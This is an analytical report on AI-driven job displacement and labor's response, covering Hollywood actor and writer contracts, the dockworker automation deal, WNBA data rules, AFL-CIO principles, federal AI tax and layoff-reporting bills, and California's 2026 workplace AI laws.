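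Robert Atkinson, president of ITIF, accused the AFL-CIO of a "Luddite-inspired campaign" and said it should instead press Congress to improve programs for displaced workers, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The AFL-CIO could do both. But his proposal would have to start with replacing Trade Adjustment Assistance, or reviving it and expanding it to cover jobs lost to technology.

### What this implies for AI

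Shuler's own example counts against reading her warning literally. Millions of factory jobs disappeared and many of the workers got little help, but there was no uprising. The example supports her much better if "revolution" means voters turning against the people in charge, although that upheaval was slow and displaced workers gained little from it.

AI could produce a different reaction if it displaces people faster. Manufacturing lost a net average of 48,000 jobs a month between 2000 and 2010. Announced job cuts blamed on AI averaged 12,900 a month in 2026 by Challenger's count, which doesn't subtract hires. AI would have to displace several times as many people to match the factory losses, and even more to produce the sudden collapse that Dimon described. Retirement and weaker hiring can absorb a slow decline, as they partly did in manufacturing, but not a collapse within a year or two.

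AI also threatens different workers than Chinese imports did. Those imports reduced employment almost three times as much among adults who had never been to college as among those who had, whereas many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, usually go to graduates. Graduates are more likely to vote and find it easier to move for work, so they may be quicker to organize politically but also less likely to spend years without a job.

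Job losses from AI would probably be less geographically concentrated than those in manufacturing, because almost every city has office workers and call centers. A town would be less likely to lose most of its income at once, as some factory towns did. But the political effect might be harder to contain, since it would not be limited to a few industrial states.

Voters would also blame someone different for jobs lost to AI. Politicians could tell factory workers that China had taken their jobs and offer them tariffs. But the employers using AI and many of the developers building it are American companies, which Congress can tax and regulate directly.

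## Contracts that limit AI and automation

Shuler's practical proposal at Davos was collective bargaining, and recent contracts in three industries have given workers some control over technology. Hollywood's writers and actors negotiated over AI, dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts over automated cranes, and the women's basketball players Shuler mentioned over data about their bodies. Only the dockworkers won a promise of new jobs when employers introduce machines.

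### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days beginning in May 2023. *In Hollywood writers' battle against AI, humans win (for now)* (Coyle, 2023) described the strike as one of the first major labor battles over generative AI. Actors began their own 118-day strike in July. Both groups also wanted more money from streaming. They bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the major studios. Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ratified their contract in October with 99% in favor, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Members of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified theirs in December with 78% in favor.

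Some actors had wanted to ban AI outright. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains that federal labor law restricts what a union can bargain over, and that employers must negotiate over only some aspects of AI. A ban would also not bind companies without a SAG-AFTRA contract, which could go on making films with AI. The union therefore negotiated rules on consent and pay.

### Copying an actor

A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of an actor's voice or likeness, which a studio can use in scenes the actor never performed. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out the rules for using these replicas.

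A studio that wants to scan an actor for a film must give 48 hours' notice, or tell the actor at the time of hiring if that is later. The actor must agree in writing and sign or initial the clause separately from the rest of the contract. If the actor is already on set that day, the studio pays for the session as ordinary work. Otherwise, it usually pays a full day's wage.

The studio then needs the actor's consent to use the replica, and must give a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do. Neither is required if the scene stays substantially as performed or scripted. To use the replica in a different film, the studio generally has to get consent again and negotiate a price of at least the minimum daily rate, even though it legally owns the replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024).

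Pay for using an actor's replica depends on how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person. If the actor earns $1,500 a day and the scenes would have taken three days, the studio owes $4,500, and often residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is shown again. The studio may save money on crew and locations, but not on the actor's wages.

The studio owes nothing extra, however, if the replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed in person, or if the actor's original fee would have covered the additional days. The studio itself estimates how many days the work would have taken. It must do so in good faith and by objective criteria, but an actor who disagrees has to challenge the estimate.

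The consent requirement also protects actors less than it seems to, because a producer can refuse to hire an actor who declines to be scanned, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024). A star can probably refuse and still get the part, but an unknown actor competing with hundreds of others probably cannot.

Extras have an additional protection that does not depend on their bargaining power. A studio cannot use their replicas to avoid hiring them, or to fill the places in a crowd that must go to extras hired on union terms. The 2023 contract increased the number of those places on the West Coast, a change SAG-AFTRA expected to create 10,700 more days of work a year.

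The weakest rules were for synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that look human but don't resemble anyone in particular. Unlike a replica, a synthetic performer isn't based on an actor whom the studio would have to pay or ask for consent. In 2023 the studios agreed only to notify the union and bargain over appropriate compensation, "if any".

### Rewriting a machine's draft

Under the writers' contract, AI is not a writer and nothing it produces counts as literary material, but the contract does not ban AI from the writing process. The table summarizes the main rules, as WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes them.

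| A studio may | A studio may not |
|---|---|
| Give a writer AI-generated text, if it says so | Conceal that the text came from AI |
| Ask a writer to turn that text into a screenplay | Pay only a rewriting fee for the work |
| Allow a writer to use AI | Require a writer to use AI |

The rule on fees matters most because studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script. If a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, a studio without the rule could generate a poor script with AI, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000. Under the contract, the writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay and receives the full $100,000. The AI text also cannot reduce the writer's share of the credit.

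These rules protect writers whom a studio has hired. If writers who choose to use AI become much faster, a studio might hire fewer writers, and no rule in the table would prevent that.

### What changed in 2026

Both unions reached new four-year deals in the spring of 2026, before their old contracts ran out. The WGA (2026) announced that about 90% of voting writers approved their deal, and Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voting actors did the same.

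The writers gained little on AI. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, a studio that licenses their scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the union, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. The studio does not have to agree to pay, and the writers can't block the license.

The actors gained more than the writers. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes that close gaps in the 2023 rules. Studios can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, so the new contract makes clear that the same protections apply to these replicas. From July 2027, studios will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. Actors who supply their own replicas will get at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a human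 performance would have earned them. But the actors got much the same right as the writers to notice and discussion about the use of performances to train AI.

The new contract also forbids studios from using an actor's replica during a strike, even if the actor had already agreed to it, when the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA had told members that such prior agreement allowed studios to keep using the replica. Without the new rule, replicas could eventually have made actors' strikes much less effective by letting studios continue work without the actors.

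The hardest negotiations were about synthetic performers. Observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A studio that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a human for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the tax was unacceptable because studios had not yet used synthetic performers and the problem was still hypothetical.

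The studios instead said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic performer adds value even compared with a replica of a real actor. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration, where damages can exceed what a human would have earned. Limiting damages to $5,000 for wrongly replacing a $5,000 performance would do little to deter a studio.

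The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the whole process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter studios. That seems plausible for a single role in an otherwise normal production, but less so for a film with 20 synthetic characters, where the savings could justify the wait and the risk.

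### Enforcement and employment

There is little public evidence of how well the AI rules work. The WGA's page on AI, updated in November 2026, lists court briefs, bills that the union supports and a letter urging studios to stop AI companies from taking writers' work, but no case in which the union enforced the AI rules against a studio. Studios may be obeying the rules, but violations may also be hard to detect, since a writer cannot easily tell whether a producer's outline came from a chatbot. Shuler argued in October 2025 that contracts need to be backed by heavy legal penalties for misusing AI, according to *AFL-CIO’s Shuler* in People's World.

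The contracts have not prevented a sharp fall in work. The WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. The strikes had halted production for much of 2023, and studios were already cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming. Work had not fully recovered by 2026, when the union said "industry contraction" had reduced the number of jobs and strained its health fund. The union did not blame AI, and the figures do not measure how much AI contributed.

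Rules on how a studio treats its writers do not determine how many shows it makes. Staffing rules come closer to protecting employment because they apply whatever a studio's reason for cutting jobs. On some shows, studios must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, or head writer. The 2026 contract extends this requirement to more pay-television and streaming series from 2027.

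### The docks

In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) went on strike for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. Fortune (2025) put their number at 45,000, while FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* says the resulting contract covers 24,000 workers who handle containers at 14 ports. The union and the employers, represented by the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), first agreed on a 62% pay increase over six years. The strike could have resumed if they had not also agreed on automation by 15 January 2025. They reached that agreement a week early, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, Fortune reported.

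The contract, which expires in September 2030, forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". Employers must also talk to the union much earlier, before they buy equipment or software, according to Supply Chain Dive. This is close to the "upstream" involvement Shuler wanted for bus drivers, but it gives the union more power. If the union objects to a new technology, an arbitrator decides whether employers can go ahead, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*.

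Employers can still introduce semi-automated machines, such as the rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in the yard, according to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted*. Before the deal, the union complained that these cranes already did about 95% of their work alone, and that an operator took over only to lower the container the last few feet onto a truck.

The union accepted such machines in return for a guarantee of new jobs with them. Suppose ten ordinary cranes need ten drivers, while two people at consoles could run ten semi-automated cranes. An employer replacing the old cranes would normally cut eight jobs. If it had to provide one job for every new crane, it would cut none, and would buy the cranes only if they moved or stored more containers. Like the pay rules for an actor's replica, the guarantee lets the employer use the technology but removes much of the saving on wages.

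The contract is also fairly generous to newcomers. According to USMX's *Master Contract*, starting pay was $27 an hour in 2024 and reaches $30 in October 2026, and new workers get the top rate after four qualifying years. Meng and Chen's concern that unions can protect existing staff at the expense of outsiders therefore applies less here, at least when new machines bring new positions.

Dockworkers have an older way to share in the gains from technology. Since 1960, employers have paid royalties on containers, originally to compensate for the work that containers eliminated. Under the new contract, the full royalty goes to the union's side, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. If a port handles a quarter more cargo with the same staff, the royalties rise by about a quarter. This partly meets Shuler's demand that workers benefit when technology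 makes them more productive.

### The objection about productivity

gCaptain's *ILA-USMX master contract agreement signing March 11* reported that port employers argue modern technology is crucial for efficiency, capacity and growth. Economists who favor automation add that a slow port raises the cost of almost everything that passes through it. In their view, the contract protects tens of thousands of well-paid workers at the expense of millions of consumers and of exporters competing with firms that use faster ports abroad.

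The union replies that people can outperform the machines. Its president, Harold Daggett, took this seriously enough to scold members for accepting shifts and then not turning up, saying such absences could jeopardize the value of the contract.

Some evidence supports the union. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2018 that automation reduced operating costs but also productivity. Employers can therefore gain from automation even when ships wait just as long, because they spend less on labor. This weakens the argument that the contract harms consumers, although the argument would become stronger if the machines improved.

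The pay increase also makes automation more attractive to employers. The top rate for a dockworker will rise from $39 an hour before the contract to $63 by its end. Over 2,000 hours a year, an employer could save an extra $48,000 by replacing the worker. The ban on full automation expires with the contract in 2030, and the union will then have to win it again from employers who have more reason to resist.

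Unions that accept automation have difficulty undoing it later. West Coast dockworkers had agreed to allow automated terminals, and driverless trucks and cranes now do the work of human operators at Long Beach. S&P Global reported that when the dockworkers' union tried to offset those concessions in its last contract talks, it won a set number of mechanics at automated terminals but not the larger crews it wanted on some equipment at conventional terminals.

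### Basketball players and their data

Players in the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA) were still negotiating when Shuler cited them at Davos. In March 2026, they unanimously approved a seven-year contract that runs through 2032, with more than 90% of players voting (Feinberg, 2026). The league announced in May that the full agreement had been signed (WNBA, 2026).

The contract regulates data more clearly than it regulates AI. Until 2028, players can choose whether to wear approved tracking devices during games. After that, the league can make the devices compulsory once a joint league-union committee decides they are ready. Teams cannot use player data in contract negotiations, according to a union summary obtained by ESPN and described in TSN's *WNBA changing possible end date to Nov. 21 under new CBA*. For instance, a team could not use a chart of a player's declining speed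 to argue for a lower salary.

This addresses one fear about data, but not Shuler's broader complaint about AI judging the players. A coach could still use AI analysis of game video to decide who plays. The union summary, as TSN described it, contains no rule against this. The IX Sports' *Unpacking the new WNBA collective bargaining agreement*, a detailed breakdown of the 409-page contract, covers electronic medical records and players' access to them but does not mention AI either.

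The players did better on sharing the gains. Their salaries and benefits now depend on a share of revenue before expenses, about 30% of the league's and 12 to 13% of the teams'. The contract never mentions AI, but if AI helps the league sell more, the players should get some of the money, subject to annual limits on the growth of total salaries.

### Comparing the contracts

| | Actors | Writers | Dockworkers | Basketball players |
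|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needed to make a replica and for most uses | Can refuse to use AI | Union or arbitrator must approve new technology | Can refuse tracking devices until at least 2028 |
| Compensation | Wages for days that a replica replaces | Full fee for rewriting AI text | New jobs with new machines, and royalties | Share of revenue |
| Prohibition | No replicas in place of strikers | No AI as a credited writer | No full automation before October 2030 | No player data in contract talks |
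| Notice | 48 hours before a scan | Disclosure of AI-generated text | Talks before employers buy equipment | No reported rule on AI |

The dockworkers won the strongest protection for jobs and struck for only three days, while the writers struck for 148. The dockworkers had more leverage because a closed port immediately delays goods for thousands of companies, most of which cannot quickly send them another way, whereas studios had finished shows to release while they waited. Most office workers have even less leverage than the writers, particularly if their employer can move the work abroad or already has software that can do some of it.

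Actors also have an advantage over most workers because audiences may want to see a particular person. The right to refuse a replica would protect a customer service agent much less, because the employer wants a program that answers questions in any voice. The employer might train that program on recordings of the agent's calls. Hollywood's unions have won only notice and discussion when studios sell their members' work for AI training, so even contracts like theirs would help the agent little.

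The biggest limitation of these contracts is that few workers have a union. About 6% of private-sector workers belonged to one in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, down from about 17% in 1983. About a third of public-sector workers were members in 2025. Union contracts also cover some nonmembers, but too few to change these percentages much. In finance and in professional and technical services, which include many of the jobs most exposed to AI, membership has been below 2% in recent years.

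Workers in those industries could organize, but they would have to win recognition and then negotiate a first contract, which often takes more than a year. An agent who learns in December that a chatbot will take over in March would be out of work long before a contract was in place.

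## What the AFL-CIO asks for and what lawmakers have done

Workers without a union contract have to rely on the law or their employer's goodwill when AI takes over their work. The AFL-CIO has had a list of rules it wants since October 2025, three months before Shuler spoke at Davos. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on AI and jobs. California had enacted some of the federation's demands, mostly those that cost employers least.

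### The Workers First Initiative

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative on AI on 15 October 2025. It said 63 unions backed the initiative, which would work through a task force of state labor federations chaired by Lorena Gonzalez of California and Chrissy Lynch of Massachusetts. The initiative's core is a four-page text, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*, which sets out eight principles.

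| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Labor rights and bargaining | Employers negotiate before adopting new technology, and help workers whose jobs it eliminates |
| Guardrails at work | Employers get consent to collect workers' data, have a human review automated decisions, and allow appeals |
| Copyright | AI companies get consent and pay before training on creative work |
| Training | Employers train workers through joint programs with unions, including apprenticeships |
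| Worker voice in research | Publicly funded AI projects include workers and unions from the start |
| Transparency and accountability | Employers explain AI decisions, let workers override them, and pay heavy penalties for harm |
| Government purchasing | Public agencies negotiate with unions before bringing in AI that affects jobs or services |
| Civil rights | Employers do not use systems that exclude people by race, gender, age or disability |

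Most of these rules would protect people who still have a job by governing how employers monitor them, judge them and use their data. The text says that AI "should not become a tool to jettison millions of workers", but it proposes no rule against this, so a company could bargain in good faith, treat everyone's data properly and still replace half its staff.

The first principle is the most demanding because it would give workers a say before the employer adopts the technology. Most American workers have no union to negotiate for them, so the federation also supports the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, a long-stalled bill that would make unions easier to form.

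### One sentence on displaced workers

The federation devotes one sentence of its principles to displaced workers. It calls for "proper" warning before an employer cuts "jobs or job functions", "meaningful" income support and help finding new work, and "effective" training. Before Davos, this was the closest the federation had come to describing a path forward. These measures resemble Dimon's remedies, though he added early retirement and a slower rollout.

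The words "or job functions" mean that an employer would have to warn workers when AI was about to take over part of their job, even if nobody was being laid off. Call center agents, for example, would hear in advance that a chatbot was going to answer the simple calls, and would have time to bargain or look for other work before it could handle the difficult ones.

But the sentence has no numbers. Two weeks' notice and two years' notice could both be "proper", and the text does not specify how much income support is meaningful, how long it should last or who should pay. Vagueness is normal in a document that dozens of unions have to approve, but it means nobody can use the principles to check whether a particular employer has met Shuler's condition.

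The federation dismisses "low-quality band-aid training programs" and prefers apprenticeships and courses that unions run jointly with employers. Unions have an obvious interest in this, since they operate what the federation calls the country's largest training system after the Department of Defense. The preference is still reasonable, because an apprentice earns a wage while learning and usually has an employer from the first day, whereas someone who finishes a short course has to find one.

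The principles do not mention taxes, although Shuler raised taxes and redistribution at Davos. They call for workers to share in the gains from AI and rely on collective bargaining to achieve this.

### The partnership with Microsoft

Shuler's example of a better approach is the federation's partnership with Microsoft. *Can unions power the AI economy?* (Brady, 2026) reports that she and Brad Smith, the company's president, met and found that they had similar priorities for preparing workers for new technology. They announced the partnership in December 2023 with three goals. Microsoft would teach union leaders and members about AI, workers would advise its developers, and the two organizations would promote policies on skills together. Microsoft also agreed to respect its employees' right to join AFL-CIO unions, which is unusual for a large technology company.

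That last commitment is arguably the most valuable part, because a union can negotiate a binding contract. The results of the other parts are hard to judge. Shuler told Brady in June 2026 that the partners worked together on training and on policies for responsible AI, but in Brady's account she did not mention a product that workers had changed or a job that the partnership had saved.

The partnership also does not bind the employers that buy Microsoft's software, and those employers decide whom to lay off.

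Other unions have made their own arrangements with AI companies. The American Federation of Teachers is training schoolteachers in AI with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the construction unions, known as the building trades, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) described rank-and-file pushback against union leaders who embrace the technology.

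Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, argued that unions have largely failed to take a stand against the rapid spread of AI, in part because some of them benefit from it. He added that union members' financial futures depend heavily on AI's success, since AI companies are holding up the stock market. The criticism is strongest where a union gets money or work from a company it may later need to oppose. It explains the AFL-CIO's lobbying less well, because the federation still attacks "Big Tech billionaires" and demands penalties that would also apply to Microsoft.

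### From revolution to elections

After Davos, Shuler's language stayed strong, but the threat she described changed. In a speech at the National Press Club on 28 April 2026, she called unregulated AI the biggest threat to working people in a lifetime and spoke at length about surveillance and safety. She described a worker who died on the job after an AI system made no allowance for poor health. Accounts of the story differ. The National Press Club reported that the worker had back pain and had asked for a different assignment, while Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reported that the worker felt ill and the system threatened dismissal.

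Shuler also presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers. In it, 95% said a human should make decisions about hiring, firing and pay. While 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, only 7% said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. She called this "a 10-to-1 gap", but the comparison is misleading because only about half of the workers said their employer used AI at all, and employers that don't monitor anyone with AI have nothing to disclose.

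She cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace about 7% of American workers within ten years. That would be roughly 11 million people, or about 95,000 a month if spread evenly, around twice the net rate at which factories lost jobs between 2000 and 2010. Many of those workers would find other jobs during the decade, as many factory workers did, so the figure is not a forecast of unemployment.

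She complained about politicians, saying "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will," and promised to hold both Donald Trump and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, to account. She said unions would meanwhile use bargaining and strikes to win what they could.

In June she tried to persuade a business audience. She told Brady that companies could develop AI "pedal to the metal, slash and burn", or could bring workers into the laboratory and benefit from what they know. She wished more chief executives would take that "leap of faith". She also answered the question she had left open at the end of the Davos panel, saying she could not point to a single industrial transition that had gone well.

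The AFL-CIO held its convention, which takes place every four years, in Minneapolis the same month. Union leaders spoke under a banner reading "AI should work for us", and delegates easily passed a resolution that told elected officials to choose between Big Tech and working people, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. The federation had not invited likely presidential candidates. At the convention, Lynch criticized a recent executive order on AI by Newsom, one of those likely candidates, as "just more research".

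The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* repeats the eight principles and adds a campaign for "worker-centered legislation in every state". It goes further than the principles by committing the federation to using strikes, bargaining and legislation to prevent job losses, and by calling on government, employers and technology companies to share responsibility for a stronger safety net. It also demands economic policies that let workers share in the gains from technology, but does not specify a tax or a rate.

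The AFL-CIO seeks much more for energy workers in a later part of the same resolution. It promises to fight for training, a route to a pension and "a new good, union job of equivalent quality" for those whom new technology displaces. The section on AI contains no such demand, only a call for a better safety net for displaced workers such as call center agents. This may be because unions have spent years negotiating over coal plant closures and because energy workers are far more likely to belong to a union.

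In its discussion of AI, the resolution uses the word "revolution" only for the technology, which it says should improve working people's lives. The main accounts of Shuler's speeches and interviews from April onward are about elections and do not include another warning of revolution. *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles* (Gruenberg, 2026) reported that the federation planned to field 50,000 "election protectors". *Unions to mobilize army of 22,500 election workers by July 3* (Gruenberg, 2026) reported that it also wanted 22,500 people campaigning by 3 July and 180,000 by early September.

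Gruenberg (2026) reported in *State of the Unions* that Shuler was by then saying workers were "sick and tired of both parties". This was the anger she had described at Davos, now directed toward elections. She may still believe that something worse would follow if politicians did nothing, but she spent the rest of the year organizing for change by lawful means.

### Counting the layoffs

The most modest federal proposal, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would only measure AI's effect on jobs. The U.S. Senate bill, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would have to say how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI. The department would publish the results within another month and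 decide which large private companies also had to report.

Companies would also have to report jobs they decided not to refill because of AI. This is the most useful part of the bill, since existing layoff counts leave out these losses. But the rule covers only positions that somebody held in the previous quarter. A firm that grows without creating entry-level jobs would have nothing to report, so the figures would still leave out many of the young people who, the payroll data suggest, are losing out.

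Warner argued that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). That is a fair point, given how much economists disagree about AI's effect on employment. But companies would decide for themselves whether AI was the reason for a job loss, and the bill contains no penalty for a wrong answer. Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman from Nevada, complained that companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out". The bill's count would not expose companies that do this, because it relies on their own explanations.

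The Senate bill went to a committee in November 2025. Congressman Steven Horsford introduced a House version on 19 June 2026 with a Democrat from California and a Republican from Guam, according to his office's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Neither version had become law by early December.

### Taxing AI companies

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a possible presidential candidate, has proposed something far more ambitious. His Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced on 24 September 2026, would tax the largest technology companies in three ways: on digital advertising, on the use of AI and on "excess profits" from AI. The money would go into a trust fund for workers, with $30 billion from the Treasury to start it off, which the fund would later repay. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused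 ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three main uses:

- raising unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks
- grants for paid service jobs that lead to careers in work that depends on human judgment or physical presence
- support for entrepreneurs and small businesses

Unlike Trade Adjustment Assistance, the higher benefits would apparently not depend on why someone lost a job. Workers would not have to prove that AI was responsible, which would often be impossible.

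The service jobs could also help people who have never been laid off. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, said they would give experience to "entry level workers being squeezed out by AI". His endorsement appears in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). Other supporters include the presidents of the teachers' union and the Teamsters, and a former president of Microsoft.

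Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, noted that the bill would tax AI use by "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. The amount of data an AI system produces is a poor guide to how much human work it replaces. Suppose a chatbot handles 50 customers a day, as many as one human agent, and writes five kilobytes of text for each. It would use 25 taxable units a day. A single five-megabyte picture would use 500 units, as many as the chatbot uses in 20 working days. The tax could therefore fall more heavily on people making pictures for fun than on a company that had replaced its call center.

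Kelly's office did not give Roll Call an estimate of how much the taxes would raise, and the bill had no co-sponsors the day after he introduced it. Without an estimate, no one can judge whether the fund could pay for what the bill promises, particularly in a recession, when profits would fall and more people would claim benefits.

Other Democrats and their allies have proposed different taxes. A House bill by Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee would tax major AI companies at a rate that rises automatically with unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs in construction and care, Fortune (2026) reported. This would handle the recession problem better than a tax on profits, as long as the companies could still pay. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, giving the government a 50% stake and the public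 a dividend. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon announced his own plan in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

These bills are closer to what Shuler said at Davos about taxes and redistribution than the AFL-CIO's own principles are. None had become law by early December, and Roll Call reported in September that Democrats had not united around a single plan.

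### California's laws

The states have moved faster. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed four bills on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body, sponsored bills in the package and declared victory. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) described the four bills as limits on how employers can use AI to dismiss and watch workers.

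Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire anyone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check its output against other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The worker must receive a written notice that describes the data the system used and names someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California bans AI-only firing decisions with No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

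Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025, objecting that it would have forced businesses to send notices about even the most innocuous software. The new law focuses on discipline and dismissal, where software mistakes do the most damage.

California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. Under Senate Bill 951, they must now include information about AI when it wholly or substantially caused the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not lengthen the notice period, cover smaller layoffs or raise the penalties. The other two bills restrict software that infers workers' emotions or reads signals from their nervous systems, and ban surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

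In April Shuler said that employers must not "fire us by app" or watch workers in the bathroom, and five months later California had laws on both. The wider package of laws also protects the right of doctors and other licensed health workers to use their own judgment when a clinic uses AI, which is close to the federation's demand that workers be able to override AI. Gonzalez, who had called for action for more than a year, said that the state was only beginning "to put guardrails on AI at work", according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

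Her caution was justified, because the No Robo Bosses Act restricts software that decides whom to fire, not software that does a worker's job. A manager who decides, without consulting any software, to replace 60 agents with a chatbot complies with the act. The layoff law does apply to that manager, but it gives the agents more information, not more time or money.

The layoff law may also change what companies say about AI's role in layoffs. Employers sometimes exaggerate that role because it impresses investors. They have no such incentive in a legal notice to workers and officials, so some might report that AI was only a minor cause. Comparing the notices with what the same companies tell their shareholders could then help show where they exaggerated.

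California laws signed in September normally take effect on the following 1 January, generally too late to help workers who lose their jobs in December 2026.

### Three years of preemption

Whether states can keep passing such laws depends partly on Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal safety rules on the largest AI developers. In exchange, for three years it would override (preempt) state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

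The draft exempts state laws on the use or deployment of AI. On a plain reading, that would protect California's rules on dismissals and layoffs, since they cover how employers use AI rather than how developers build it. California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of advanced models are at risk, as is a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. The training data law matters to the AFL-CIO because writers, actors and musicians want to know whether AI companies have trained on their work.

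Critics expected a broader effect. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned the minimum standard in state law into a maximum. Development could also be hard to distinguish from use. If a state required the makers of hiring software to test it for racial bias, for example, a company could argue in court that the rule regulates how it develops its model.

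Labor unions and consumer groups objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours even though three of its six sponsors were Democrats, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors had released it for comment before formally introducing it, and it had not become law by early December. In November another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, started a new dispute over state and local powers, as the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) shows.

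### The case against new rules

Employers object mainly to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of the cost of complying and the risk of penalties, Xinhua reported. The layoff law should add little expense, because employers already have to send the notice and only need to add to it. Checking decisions by hand would cost more. If each review takes an hour, a company making 500 such decisions a year needs 500 hours, about a quarter of one full-time job. The risk of lawsuits is harder to estimate, because courts will have to decide when an employer has relied "primarily" on a system.

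The administration's main argument is about growth and China. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI and jobs as a hoax and describes the technology as necessary for competing with China, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026). In his 2025 AI Action Plan, he told federal agencies to remove "burdensome" rules, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*.

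Shuler replies that choosing between competitiveness and workers' rights is a "false choice". The federation argues that AI projects usually fail when managers ignore the people who do the work, so involving workers would make American companies more competitive. It offers little evidence for this in the principles. A better reply is that the China argument applies to some rules much more than others. Giving a call center agent sixty days' notice does not slow the training of a new model, but giving unions a veto over new technology could slow its adoption. A country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind even if its laboratories are ahead.

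The third objection is that companies operating nationally have to follow different rules in every state, which businesses call a patchwork. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn argued for a single federal law in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*. By the AFL-CIO's count, around 40 states had already passed some legislation on AI by October 2025, and its plan for a law in every state would make the patchwork worse.

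Unions answer that states are acting because Congress has not. American employers have also long dealt with unemployment benefits and layoff notice rules that vary by state. One federal standard would be simpler for everyone, and the AFL-CIO would presumably welcome a strong one. But it opposes proposals that would remove state protections without replacing them with equally strong ones.

### A call center worker in December 2026

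Suppose a large company has a call center with 200 full-time agents. In mid-December 2026 it introduces a chatbot and lays off 60 of the agents, including one who earns $800 a week and has no union.

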